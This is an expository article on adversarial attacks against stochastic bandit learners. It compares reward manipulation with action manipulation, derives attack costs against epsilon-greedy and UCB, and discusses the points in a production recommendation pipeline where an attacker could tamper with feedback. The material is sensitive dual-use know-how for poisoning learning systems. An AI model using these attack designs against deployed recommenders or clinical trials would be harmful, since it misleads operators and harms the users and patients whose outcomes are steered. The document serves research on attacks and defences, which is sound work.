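# Action Manipulation and Reward Manipulation as Attacks on Stochastic Bandit Algorithms

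## Stochastic bandits and how feedback can steer them

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm chooses one of a fixed set of options in each round and observes a payoff for that option only. It does not know at the start which option is best, and the payoffs it receives while learning count toward its total. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, but the original motive was the clinical trial, where researchers must decide which of several treatments to give the next patient (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, 2012). In the stochastic version, each option has its own fixed distribution of payoffs, and each payoff is an independent draw from it.

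A stochastic bandit algorithm learns only from the feedback it receives, so whoever controls the feedback can steer its choices. In reward manipulation, the attacker alters the payoff before the algorithm receives it. In action manipulation, the attacker replaces the option the algorithm picked with another, and the algorithm records that option's genuine payoff under the one it picked. Both attacks exploit the fact that good bandit algorithms soon stop trying options that look inferior.

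### Choosing which article to show

For each visitor, a news site must choose one article from a pool to show in the prominent slot on its front page. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated this choice on the Yahoo! front page as a bandit problem. Each article is an option. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so an article's average reward is its click-through rate. The site gets no feedback on the articles it did not show.

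That last fact makes the problem hard. Suppose one article has drawn 5 clicks in 100 showings and another has drawn none in 10. The second looks worse, but an article with a true click-through rate of 6% would get no clicks in 10 showings more than half the time. If the site always shows the current leader, which researchers call exploitation, it may never learn whether the second article is better. Testing the other articles, called exploration, can reveal this but wastes visitors on poor articles if the site keeps testing everything. A bandit algorithm is a rule for dividing the rounds between exploitation and exploration.

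Yahoo!'s actual system also used information about each visitor, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. The plain version ignores differences between visitors and treats each visit as an independent draw from the same population. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) defends a similar assumption as a reasonable approximation for the same page.

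### Arms, rewards and regret

A stochastic bandit has K options, called arms. In each round t of T, an algorithm, the learner, picks an arm I_t and receives a reward r_t. Arm i has an unknown mean reward μ_i. The best arm, i_O, has the highest mean, μ_max, and the gap of any other arm i is gap_i = μ_max − μ_i.

For each arm i, the learner keeps a pull count N_i(t), which is the number of times it has picked that arm up to round t, and an empirical mean, which is the average reward it received in those rounds. The learners below base every decision on these two numbers, the round number and some fixed settings, so false feedback directly affects their decisions.

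How fast an empirical mean approaches the true mean depends on the noise. The usual assumption is that rewards are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, for every real number λ,

E[exp(λ(r − μ_i))] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2).

Rewards are σ-sub-Gaussian if they are normal with standard deviation σ or confined to an interval of length 2σ. Clicks, which lie between 0 and 1, therefore satisfy the assumption with σ = 1/2. The assumption yields a concentration inequality, which *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) states for σ = 1. For general σ, the probability that an arm's empirical mean exceeds its true mean by more than u after s unmanipulated pulls is at most exp(−s u²/(2σ²)). Quadrupling the number of pulls therefore halves the error u for the same probability bound.

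The standard measure of a learner's performance is its pseudo-regret, the expected reward it loses compared with always playing the best arm:

pseudo-regret = T·μ_max − E[μ_{I_1} + … + μ_{I_T}] = Σ_i gap_i · E[N_i(T)].

The second form says that each pull of arm i costs gap_i, so one only has to count pulls. It is the standard decomposition in the field, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents the bandit as reinforcement learning with a single state, still builds its treatment on it. Pseudo-regret compares means and leaves out the luck of the individual draws. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the reason: random fluctuations in the rewards are typically of order √T, and they would swamp the much smaller quantity that a good learner achieves, which is of order log T. (Logarithms here are natural ones. "O(log T)" means at most a constant times log T for large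 T.)

### Two learners

Two algorithms serve as the victims in most of the work on these attacks. Both begin by pulling every arm once.

The first, epsilon-greedy, explores in round t with probability ε_t by picking an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest empirical mean. If ε_t is constant, the learner picks random arms in a fixed share of rounds, so its pseudo-regret grows in proportion to T. The usual remedy is to decay exploration as ε_t = min{1, cK/t} for some constant c. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about log T, the learner then explores in roughly cK log T rounds, or c log T per arm.

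Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the known guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1 sets the constant c to 1/d², with d smaller than the smallest gap, so a gap of 0.1 means c above 100. A smaller c can still work when the noise is low. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, the founding analysis of reward manipulation, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) ran a two-armed example with a gap of 0.1, σ = 0.1 and ε_t = 1/t, which is c = 1/2. Without an attack, the learner picked the inferior arm 6 times in 10,000 rounds, and random exploration accounts for about five of those.

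The second learner is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. It does not explore at random. In each round after the first K it picks the arm with the highest index

(empirical mean of arm i) + 3σ √(log t / N_i(t−1)).

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for an arm with few pulls, shrinks as the learner pulls that arm, and grows slowly, with log t, while the learner pulls other arms. An arm can therefore have the highest index because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely pulled it.

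The factor 3 comes from setting α = 4.5, as Jun and colleagues do, in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's general formula for the bonus, which gives σ √(2α log t / N_i) = 3σ √(log t / N_i). With this bonus, the concentration inequality implies that an arm with a given number of pulls has a true mean above its index with probability at most t^(−4.5). *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020), which introduced the second kind of attack, uses the same index. Both papers therefore analyze attacks on the same algorithm, which will make the attack costs easier to compare.

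### How often a good learner picks an inferior arm

Both learners, suitably tuned, have pseudo-regret of O(log T). A bound of this kind on the total also limits the pulls of every single arm. Jun and colleagues give the argument in two lines. Suppose the pseudo-regret is at most C log T. It is a sum of terms gap_i · E[N_i(T)], none of them negative, so each term alone is at most C log T. Dividing by the gap gives

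E[N_i(T)] ≤ (C / gap_i) · log T

for every inferior arm, assuming a single best arm. The argument never looks inside the algorithm. Any learner with logarithmic regret abandons inferior arms at this rate, because picking them more often would be the regret.

For UCB a rough calculation also supplies the constant. After many rounds the learner has pulled the best arm so often that its bonus is close to zero and its index is close to μ_max. Ignore the noise in the empirical means. The learner then returns to arm i only when

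μ_i + 3σ √(log t / N_i) ≥ μ_max,

that is, when the bonus at least covers the gap. Solving for N_i gives

N_i ≤ 9σ² log t / gap_i².

So the learner pulls an inferior arm about 9σ² log T / gap² times before stopping. Halving the gap or doubling the noise level σ quadruples this count. With σ = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 and ten million rounds, the formula gives 145 pulls. Jun and colleagues report 156 in an unattacked UCB run of that length. They state the gap of 0.1 only for the companion epsilon-greedy run, but if the UCB run used the same gap, the formula agrees well with their result.

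The calculation ignores noise, which a proof must account for. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi observe that when UCB picks an inferior arm, at least one of three things must hold: the best arm's index has fallen below its true mean, the inferior arm's empirical mean exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus, or the bonus is still larger than half the gap. The first two are rare enough to add only a constant to the expected count, however long the learner runs. The third can hold only while N_i is below 36σ² log T / gap². The proven bound is four times the rough count because it allows for an error as large as the bonus.

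More recent work shows that the rough count is much the better description of what happens. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, proved that for normal noise, and with log T in the bonus in place of log t, the number of pulls of each arm stays close to a non-random value. With the factor 3 in the bonus, that value is

(1/√n* + gap_i / (3σ √log T))^(−2),

where n* is the corresponding count for the best arm. When n* is large the first term hardly matters and the expression reduces to 9σ² log T / gap_i². It stops doing so when the gap is so small that T rounds barely suffice to detect it. In the example above that means gaps in the region of 0.0004. Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, showed for sub-Gaussian rewards in general, and with a bonus of √(2 log T / N_i), that the counts settle down in the same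 way. At σ = 1 that bonus is less than half the size of the one used here.

Lai and Robbins showed that, for normal rewards, any learner that does well on every bandit problem must in the long run pull each inferior arm at least about 2σ² log T / gap² times in expectation. UCB with the factor 3 makes 4.5 times as many pulls as this minimum. Thompson sampling, another popular learner, draws a plausible mean for each arm at random from its current estimates and plays the arm with the highest draw. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, showed that the typical pull counts of its standard normal version match the minimum. The best-known learners thus pull inferior arms a logarithmic number of times, with constants that differ by single-digit factors.

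### Turning the learner's own rule against it

The pull-count argument concerns the arm that is best according to the feedback. This is the arm that is actually best when there is no attacker, but an attacker can make a different arm appear best.

Suppose an attacker wants the learner to choose a particular inferior arm, the target, in almost every round. By convention, the target is arm K. An arm's apparent mean is the average reward that the learner comes to attribute to it under attack, and the apparent gap of any other arm is the target's apparent mean minus that arm's. If every apparent gap is positive, the learner faces what looks like an ordinary bandit problem with arm K as the best arm. Its usual guarantee then implies that it picks each of the other K − 1 arms O(log T) times and the target in the remaining T − O(log T) rounds. UCB pulls each non-target arm about 9σ² log T / (apparent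 gap)² times, which is the usual rough count with the apparent gap in place of the true one.

The attacker can leave the target's feedback alone and act only when the learner picks another arm, making that arm look worse. These rounds are few because the attack steers the learner to the target. With ten arms, σ = 0.1 and an apparent gap of 0.1 for each non-target arm, the rough count gives about 1,300 such rounds in ten million. Making the target look better than it is would be impractical because, as Jun and colleagues point out, a successful attacker would have to act whenever the learner picks the target, which is nearly always.

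The simplest case is the oracle attack, in which the attacker knows all the true means. Jun and colleagues prove that an oracle who lowers the rewards of the better arms to just below the target's mean succeeds against any learner with logarithmic regret, with total changes of O(log T). Liu and Lai state a similar result for an oracle who swaps every non-target choice for the worst arm. If the target is not itself the worst arm, the learner picks it in T − O(log T) rounds, and the attacker makes O(log T) swaps. In both attacks, the altered feedback of each arm still comes from a fixed distribution, so the learner's regret guarantee still applies. An attacker who must estimate the means while attacking produces feedback that shifts over time, so this general argument does not apply, and both papers have to analyze the learner's rule in detail.

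Epsilon-greedy ignores feedback in its exploration rounds, so an attacker cannot stop it from pulling each non-target arm about c log T times. The attacker can at most make it choose the target arm in every exploitation round, but that is enough for the target arm to be chosen in all but a logarithmic number of rounds.

An attack succeeds if the learner picks the target in T − o(T) rounds, in expectation or with high probability, while the attack cost grows more slowly than T. Here o(T) is any quantity whose ratio to T shrinks to zero as T grows. For reward manipulation, the cost is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards; for action manipulation, it is the number of rounds in which the attacker swaps the action. Without the condition on cost, the criterion would be easy to meet, since an attacker free to interfere in every round could inflate the target's rewards. Under a successful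 attack, the learner loses μ_max − μ_K in almost every round, so its pseudo-regret grows in proportion to T instead of logarithmically, as it would without interference.

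## What each attacker controls, and why a changed action acts indirectly

In each round, the reward attacker acts after the environment has produced a reward, while the action attacker acts before the reward exists. Most of the differences between the two attacks come from this timing.

### One round under each protocol

Under reward manipulation, as Jun and colleagues define it, a round runs as follows.

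1. The learner picks arm I_t.
2. The environment draws a genuine reward r_t^0 from arm I_t.
3. The attacker sees I_t and r_t^0 and chooses a number α_t.
4. The learner receives r_t = r_t^0 − α_t and records it under arm I_t.

A positive α_t lowers the reward, a negative α_t raises it, and α_t = 0 leaves it unchanged. The attack cost over T rounds is |α_1| + … + |α_T|, and the protocol does not limit the size of any single α_t.

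Under action manipulation, as Liu and Lai define it, the attacker's move comes second.

1. The learner picks arm I_t.
2. The attacker sees I_t and passes arm I_t^0 to the environment. If it does not attack, I_t^0 = I_t.
3. The environment draws a reward r_t from arm I_t^0.
4. The learner and the attacker both see r_t. The learner records it under arm I_t, while the attacker knows that it came from arm I_t^0.

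The action-manipulation attack cost is the number of rounds in which I_t^0 differs from I_t, so a swap between two nearly equal arms adds as much to this cost as a swap from the best arm to the worst. The total is not directly comparable to the reward-manipulation attacker's cost, which is an amount of reward.

At first, the attacker in both papers does not know the true means and knows only the noise parameter σ, which the learner also knows. Both attackers can still estimate the means correctly over time. The reward attacker averages the original rewards r_t^0, and the action attacker averages each reward under the arm that actually produced it. The learner has only the corrupted averages. Liu and Lai call this difference an information gap, and their attack relies on it.

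An action attacker can explore the arms itself, because it chooses which arm the environment samples in every round it attacks. A reward attacker learns about an arm only when the learner picks it, and a successful attack makes the learner pick most arms rarely. Neither paper mentions this advantage of action attacks. However, the action attacker must commit to a swap before it knows the reward.

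Some papers assume a reward attacker who cannot see the learner's choice before corrupting the feedback. In a model by Lykouris and co-authors that Jun and colleagues discuss, the attacker must prepare a change for every arm in advance, and the round's corruption is measured as the largest of those changes, whichever arm the learner picks. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Reward Suppression* that work on robust learners typically assumes this kind of attacker. A guarantee against such an attacker does not necessarily hold against one who sees I_t first.

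### Where an attacker could sit

In a deployed system, the choice and the reward travel as separate messages, often through different machines. Jun and colleagues motivate their attack with such distributed systems. They cite, for example, Microsoft's Decision Service, which Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*.

The Decision Service picked news stories for the MSN homepage. When a visitor opened the page, software on MSN's servers chose an article and sent a record of the choice, labelled with a unique key, to a component called the Join Service. If the visitor clicked, the browser reported the click separately. The Join Service waited ten minutes for a click, matched it to the recorded choice by the key, and passed the pair to the component that updated the model. MSN's servers received a new model every five minutes.

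Jun and colleagues name two places where an attacker could change rewards: where the system joins the reward to the selected arm, and where it sends the joined pairs to the module that updates the learner. In the Decision Service, these would be the Join Service and its link to the learning component. At either place, the attacker can see I_t and r_t^0 for the current round and all earlier ones, as the protocol assumes. A visitor's browser is a much weaker position because it handles only that visitor's clicks.

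Falsifying a reward need not even involve forging a message. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that a system assign a default reward, for instance 0, when no feedback arrives in time. Under that rule, an attacker who blocks the report of a click has turned a reward of 1 into a 0. (Their paper concerns data errors and not attacks, so this and the other attack routes through the Decision Service given here are inferences from its design.)

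Liu and Lai suggest that an attacker could manipulate actions by intercepting and modifying the data packets that carry action decisions and rewards across a network. In the web interface of the Decision Service, the attacker would only have to change the action. The service answers a request with a chosen action and an event ID, and the application later reports the reward under that ID. If an attacker changes the action but not the ID, the site shows a different article and reports the visitor's genuine reaction under the original ID. The Join Service then matches that reaction to the article the learner picked, which the visitor never saw.

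Action manipulation works only if the system logs the learner's choice before the swap happens. Agarwal and colleagues report that many pipelines log the final action instead. MSN's editors sometimes locked an article in place, such as during breaking news, which could override the algorithm's choice. A typical system would record only the editors' article. If a malicious swap were logged the same way, the learner would credit the reward to the arm that earned it, and its estimates would stay sound.

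The Decision Service deliberately logs the action when the algorithm chooses it, because the log also stores the probability of that choice, which would be wrong for any action substituted later. But if something changes the action afterward and the log isn't corrected, the logged action differs from the one carried out, and action manipulation depends on this mismatch.

MSN's system would also have limited both attackers because it ran epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate of 33%. An attacker who controlled every exploitation round could make the learner pick the target in about two thirds of all rounds, plus the target's share of the random third. This is a serious threat, but it is less than the near-total control in the theorems, where the learner picks the target in T − o(T) rounds.

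More recent work questions whether attackers have such access. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) calls round-by-round manipulation and unbounded changes unrealistic. Its attacker can only insert a limited number of fake feedback records, each with a reward in a valid range. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, the attacker inserts fake records before deployment, when the operator initializes the learner with historical data, and an attack is measured by how many it uses. The motivating example is Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and refund their purchases in return for five-star reviews.

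A fake record resembles a falsified reward because the attacker chooses the reward value, but the attacker also invents the choice of arm, since no real round took place. Of the three attacks, this is the most plausible for an ordinary seller, because posting fake reviews requires no access to the operator's machines.

Liu and Lai say repeatedly that action manipulation is harder to carry out than reward manipulation because it "can impact but does not have direct control of the reward signal". This is a good argument about control, but it does not settle which attack is easier to mount. In the web interface of the Decision Service, the action and the reward travel between the same two endpoints, so an attacker on that connection could change either.

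### The average that builds up under a swapped arm

To see why a swap acts only indirectly, consider the rewards that the learner has recorded under some arm i. There are N_i of them. Let N_ij be the number of these rounds in which the attacker passed arm j to the environment, so that N_ii counts the rounds it left alone. The rewards in the N_ij redirected rounds are genuine draws from arm j, and they average about μ_j. Over all N_i rounds the average is therefore about

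apparent mean of arm i = Σ_j (N_ij / N_i) · μ_j.

The apparent mean is a mixture of the true means, and the attacker's only influence on it is through the weights N_ij / N_i.

The learner's actual empirical mean differs from the mixture by noise. Liu and Lai prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all arms and all rounds after the first K at once, the difference is smaller than

σ √( (2K / N_i) · log(π² N_i² / (3δ)) ).

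The proof splits the rewards recorded under arm i into K groups, one for each arm that actually produced them. It bounds the error in each group with an ordinary concentration inequality, then adds the bounds. The total is largest when the groups are the same size, which gives the factor K. With three arms, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 recorded pulls, the bound is about 0.033.

A different argument, which Liu and Lai do not use, removes the factor K. The attacker must choose I_t^0 before the environment draws the reward. Whatever rule it follows, the deviation r_t − μ_{I_t^0} thus has mean zero given everything that happened earlier. Sums of such deviations obey the same concentration inequality as sums of independent ones, so there is no need to split them into groups. The bound becomes

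σ √( (2 / N_i) · log(π² K N_i² / (3δ)) ),

which is about 0.020 in the same example. An action attacker can choose which arm's noise the learner receives, but it has no means of biasing that noise.

A reward attacker can do much more, because it sees r_t^0 before it acts. It can cancel the noise and show the learner the same reward every time arm i comes up. In each attacked round, Jun and colleagues' attacks compute the smallest α_t that brings the arm's empirical mean down to a chosen level. An action attacker can redirect a pull to a bad arm, but that arm may return a high reward by chance, and the attacker can then only try again in a later round.

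The mixture formula also limits how far the apparent mean can move. A weighted average cannot lie below the smallest of the numbers it averages or above the largest. The apparent mean of every arm therefore stays between the lowest true mean and the highest, however many swaps the attacker makes. (This is why the worst arm is such a difficult target.)

A single swap changes the expected reward in its round from μ_{I_t} to μ_{I_t^0}, a change of at most μ_max − μ_min, the difference between the best arm and the worst. TheIR effect on the average of arm i is this change divided by N_i. Liu and Lai use this bound to design their defence. If the attacker makes at most A swaps in total, the apparent mean of arm i lies within (A / N_i) · (μ_max − μ_min) of the true mean, so swaps can do little to lower the apparent mean of an arm that already has many unattacked pulls.

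### Three arms

In a three-arm example, the arms have means 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, each with normal noise (σ = 0.1), and the attacker's target is arm 3. Without an attack, the learner settles on arm 1. Arm 2 already looks worse than the target, so the attacker needs to bring the apparent mean of arm 1 below 0.5.

The example needs a third arm. With only arms 1 and 3, the target would also be the worst arm, and the attacker could at best make the two arms look equal, by redirecting every pull of arm 1 to the target.

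The table lists some apparent means for arm 1 and how each attacker can produce them. The entries follow from the mixture formula, and the example is not from the literature. Each share is a fraction of the rounds in which the learner picks arm 1, and each amount is the change in reward in every such round.

| Apparent mean of arm 1 | Action manipulation | Reward manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | impossible | add 0.3 |
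| 0.9 | no swaps | no change |
| 0.55 | half to arm 2 | subtract 0.35 |
| 0.5 | all to arm 3, or 4/7 to arm 2 | subtract 0.4 |
| 0.45 | 5/6 to arm 3 and 1/6 to arm 2 | subtract 0.45 |
| 0.2 | all to arm 2 | subtract 0.7 |
| 0 | impossible | subtract 0.9 |
| −5 | impossible | subtract 5.9 |

An action attacker can give arm 1 any apparent mean from 0.2 to 0.9 by choosing the shares. Values strictly between two true means require a mixture, which is simplest to produce by randomizing. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) does this in a setting where rewards also depend on information about each round. When the learner picks a non-target arm, the attacker changes the choice to the target arm with some probability and to the worst arm otherwise. If rewards don't depend on such information, an attacker who wants an apparent mean of m picks the target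 with probability (m − μ_W) / (μ_K − μ_W), where μ_W is the mean of the worst arm. For m = 0.45 this is 0.25/0.3, or 5/6.

Only values below 0.5 serve the attacker's purpose. Under action manipulation, the apparent gap between the target and arm 1 can be at most 0.3, which the attacker achieves by sending every pull of arm 1 to arm 2. Reward manipulation has no such limit. The number of times UCB returns to an inferior arm falls with the square of the apparent gap, so a reward attacker can turn UCB away from arm 1 sooner by making larger changes, whereas an action attacker cannot widen the gap beyond what the existing arms allow.

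The attackers also differ in how fast they can move the learner's average for an arm. Suppose the learner has pulled arm 1 a hundred times without interference and has an average of 0.9. If an action attacker redirects the next pull to arm 2, the average falls to about 0.893. Ignoring noise, the attacker would need to redirect 134 pulls to bring it below 0.5. A reward attacker can lower it to 0.499 in one round by showing the learner a reward of −39.6.

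A reward of −39.6 is absurd if rewards are clicks or star ratings, and an operator who checks the range of incoming data would reject it. If valid rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward attacker can do no better than show a 0 each time, and it needs 81 rounds. (Normal noise can leave this range, so this example assumes other distributions with the same means.) The limit shrinks the reward attacker's reachable range from the whole number line to the interval from 0 to 1. This interval still contains the action attacker's range of 0.2 to 0.9, but the two are no longer very different. If one of the arms were an article that nobody clicks, both ranges would start at 0.

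Bounds on the reward can matter even more outside the bandit setting. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners whose decisions also affect the situations they face next. With bounded rewards, neither reward manipulation nor action manipulation alone could guarantee a successful attack, but combining them could. With unbounded rewards, reward manipulation alone was enough. Much of the reward attacker's advantage thus comes from the assumption that it can set the reward to any value.

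### Imitating a swap by changing the reward

In *Action-Manipulation Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, the conference version of their work, Liu and Lai note that swapping the chosen arm for another can be viewed as changing the reward to a random draw from the other arm's distribution. They use this to explain why action manipulation is the more restricted attack. More precisely, a reward attacker who can sample from every arm's distribution can reproduce any action attack, though their paper does not state this.

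In each round, the learner picks arm i, and the environment draws r_t^0 from it. The reward attacker determines which arm j the action attacker would have sent to the environment. If j = i, it leaves the reward unchanged. Otherwise, it draws its own sample X from the distribution of arm j and sets α_t = r_t^0 − X. The learner then receives r_t^0 − α_t = X, which has the same distribution as the reward after a real swap. The learner's next choice therefore also has the same distribution under both attacks. By the same argument in every later round, the learner picks every arm with the same probabilities as under the action attack.

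Imitating a swap from arm i to arm j has cost |r_t^0 − X|, whose expected value is between |μ_i − μ_j| and |μ_i − μ_j| + √2·σ. The upper bound holds because σ-sub-Gaussian rewards have variance at most σ². If the original attack makes O(log T) swaps in expectation, the expected cost of the imitation is therefore also O(log T). So for every successful action manipulation attack with logarithmic cost, there is an equally successful reward manipulation attack whose cost is the same up to a constant factor.

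Often the attacker needs no separate samples. If the arms differ only in their means, as in the three-arm example, subtracting μ_i − μ_j from a genuine reward from arm i gives it exactly the distribution of arm j. With clicks, the attacker can make an article with a 6% click-through rate look like one with a 2% rate by deleting each click with probability 2/3. The remaining feedback is indistinguishable from that of a 2% article, and the attacker changes the reward by an average of 0.04 per round, the difference between the two rates.

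The assumption about samples still limits the argument. A reward attacker who does not know the arms would have to learn arm j's distribution from the rounds in which the learner picks it, and under attack these may be few. The action attacker can get a fresh draw of arm j from the environment whenever it wants one. So the argument shows that the reward attacker can achieve at least as much as the action attacker when both know the arms, but the case where neither does needs a separate analysis.

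Action manipulation cannot imitate every reward manipulation. As the table shows, no sequence of swaps gives arm 1 an apparent mean of 0 or 1.2. Swaps also cannot produce a constant reward when every arm is noisy. Even for means between 0.2 and 0.9, a swap may be unable to reproduce the distribution of a falsified reward. Subtracting 0.35 from every reward of arm 1 leaves a single cluster around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Redirecting half of the pulls to arm 2 gives the same average but two clusters, around 0.9 and 0.2, and a standard deviation of about 0.36. A learner that looked at more than the average could notice this difference. It could not do so if the rewards were clicks, because a random mixture of zeros and ones from two articles looks like the feedback of one article with an intermediate click-through rate.

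### What happens outside the learner's records

The reward attacker has the advantage in almost every respect so far, but this comparison covers only the learner's records. The action attacker also changes what happens in the world in the round it attacks, which the reward attacker cannot do.

In a clinical trial, the three arms could be treatments and the reward a measure of the patient's recovery. Jun and colleagues mention that an attacker could funnel patients in such a trial toward one treatment or lead researchers to a wrong conclusion about it. Suppose the learner assigns a patient to treatment 1, the best one. Under reward manipulation, the patient receives treatment 1 and recovers as patients on it normally do, but the attacker then falsifies the recorded outcome. Under action manipulation, the patient receives treatment 2, the worst one, which lowers the expected recovery from 0.9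 to 0.2. The outcome is recorded accurately but attributed to treatment 1.

Under both attacks, nearly all later patients receive treatment 3 and lose 0.4 in expected recovery. Over a long horizon, this loss makes up most of the total damage, so the two attacks do about equal damage overall. But for patients in the swapped rounds, the difference between the attacks is as large as the problem allows, because the attacker's most effective swap is to the worst treatment.

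The definition of pseudo-regret has to account for this. The sum given earlier counts the means of the arms that the learner picks, which is correct as long as the environment plays them. Liu and Lai instead define pseudo-regret through the rewards that the learner receives. The two definitions agree when there is no attack. When a swap replaces arm 1 with arm 2, Liu and Lai's definition counts a loss of 0.7, while the earlier sum counts none. Their definition doesn't suit reward manipulation, because the attacker has falsified the received reward. Counting the mean of the arm that the environment plays works for both attacks. Neither paper has to state the definition this way, because each treats one kind of attack.

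The attacks also damage the data differently. After action manipulation, every recorded reward is genuine and the total is what the learner earned, but some rewards are recorded under the wrong arm. The trial's staff could correct the data if they had an independent record of which treatment each patient received. After reward manipulation, the arm labels are still correct, but the rewards are not. To repair them, the staff would need to get the original outcomes from medical files or examine the patients again. A news site may have no other record of a click that an attacker deleted.

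## How reward manipulation works and what it costs

### When the attacker knows the means

Let Δ_i = max(μ_i − μ_K, 0) be the amount by which arm i's mean exceeds that of the target arm K, or zero if it doesn't. In the oracle attack of Jun and colleagues, the attacker chooses a margin ξ > 0 and subtracts max(μ_i − μ_K + ξ, 0) from the reward whenever the learner picks a non-target arm i. Every non-target arm then has an apparent mean at least ξ below the target's. In the three-arm example with means 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, where arm 3 is the target, an attacker with ξ = 0.1 subtracts 0.5 from each reward of arm 1 and leaves arm 2's rewards unchanged.

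The total cost is O(log T), with a constant that depends on ξ in two ways. A wider margin makes each change larger, but it also makes UCB return less often. With the rough pull count, the cost on an arm that leads the target is about

(Δ_i + ξ) · 9σ² log T / ξ².

For arm 1 in the example, with σ = 0.1 and ten million rounds, a margin of 0.1 gives about 145 pulls and a cost of 73, while a margin of 0.5 gives about 6 pulls and a cost of 5. Lowering an arm to just below the target is therefore a poor way to attack UCB. Jun and colleagues show in an appendix that an oracle who knows T should let ξ grow like √log T, which reduces the cost to O(K√log T).

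A cruder attack subtracts the same constant A from every non-target reward. It succeeds if and only if A exceeds the largest lead any arm has over the target. With a smaller A, some arm still looks better than the target, and the learner settles on that arm. Jun and colleagues tried A = 1.2 and A = 0.8 on two arms with means 1 and 0. With 1.2, the learner picked the target in almost every round, whereas 0.8 leaves the better arm 0.2 ahead. A successful constant attack has a cost of O(A log T), and it subtracts more than necessary from every arm whose lead is much smaller than A. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) allows a different constant for each arm, which avoids some of this excess, but the attacker still needs an upper bound on every lead.

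### Why raising the target costs so much

The attacker could instead add the best arm's lead plus ξ to every reward from the target arm, but it would then have to change the reward in nearly every round. In the three-arm example with ξ = 0.1, each change is 0.5, so the changes would total almost five million over ten million rounds.

Inflating the target arm's rewards early and then stopping does not reduce the total manipulation the attacker needs. If the attacker has added C in total to the target's rewards over N_K pulls, the learner's average for the target exceeds the genuine average by C / N_K. To keep a target with mean 0.5 looking at least as good as an unmanipulated arm with mean 0.9, the attacker needs C ≥ 0.4 · N_K, however it spreads the additions over time. N_K is close to T, so C must grow linearly with T.

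Lowering the other arms' average rewards takes little manipulation because the algorithm rarely pulls those arms, so few later rewards dilute each change. Thousands of genuine rewards would dilute a change to the target arm's average.

### Attacking without knowing the means

An attacker who does not know the means can average the genuine rewards it sees before altering them. Jun and colleagues bound the error of such an average after N pulls by

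β(N) = √( (2σ² / N) · log(π² K N² / (3δ)) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the genuine average of every arm stays within β(N_i(t)) of its true mean in every round. For one arm and one value of N, the concentration inequality shows that a larger error has probability at most 6δ / (π² K N²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these bounds add up to δ over all arms and all N. With three arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.33 after one pull and 0.054 after a hundred.

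Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker enforces one condition. After every pull of a non-target arm i, the learner's average for that arm must be no higher than

ceiling = (learner's average for the target) − 2β(N_K(t)).

Let S be the sum of the rewards that the learner has so far recorded for arm i. The smallest change that satisfies the condition is

α_t = max(0, S + r_t^0 − N_i(t) · ceiling).

The attacker calculates what the sum would be with the genuine reward, then subtracts from that reward any excess over the largest sum the ceiling allows.

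Suppose the target in the three-arm example has 100 pulls and an average reward of 0.5, which puts the ceiling at about 0.392. Arm 1 has four recorded rewards with an average of 0.32, which was the ceiling when the target had only 30 pulls. The learner explores arm 1 and the environment returns 0.9. Unaltered, this reward would bring the arm's sum to 4 × 0.32 + 0.9 = 2.18. The sum must be at most 5 × 0.392 = 1.96 to keep the average within the ceiling, so the attacker subtracts 0.22. The learner sees a reward of 0.68, which is higher than the target's average, but its average for arm 1 is still only 0.392. The attacker can subtract less later because it made large cuts earlier, when it was unsure of the target's mean.

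The term 2β protects the attacker against the target's own noise. At the time of an attack, the target's average may be too high by up to β(N_K). Later it may be too low, by up to the value of β at that time, which is smaller. So it can fall by less than 2β(N_K) in total. The learner's average for arm i does not move until the learner pulls the arm again, and then the attacker can act again. As long as the error bounds hold, the target therefore has the highest average in every exploitation round. (Jun and colleagues assume for convenience that the learner pulls the target first.)

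To find the total cost, note that just after an attack the learner's average for arm i equals the ceiling. The attacker must therefore have subtracted N_i times the difference between the genuine average and the ceiling. The genuine average is at most μ_i + β(N_i), and the ceiling is at least μ_K − 3β(N_K), so the total on arm i is less than

N_i · (Δ_i + β(N_i) + 3β(N_K)).

Epsilon-greedy with ε_t = cK/t pulls each non-target arm about c log T times. Since N · β(N) grows only like σ√N, apart from logarithmic factors in N, the total cost is

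O( (Σ_i Δ_i) · log T + σK√log T ),

ignoring log log T factors. The first term is what an oracle with a tiny margin would pay. Not knowing the means adds only the second, which grows more slowly. The attacker does not need to know the exploration rate either, although the rate determines how often it has to pay.

### The extra margin against UCB

Being slightly ahead is not enough against UCB, because the bonus of an arm that the learner isn't pulling keeps growing. Jun and colleagues therefore lower the ceiling by a further constant Δ_0 > 0. The attacker does nothing in the first K rounds. From then on, it uses the same formula for α_t with the ceiling

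(learner's average for the target) − 2β(N_K(t−1)) − Δ_0.

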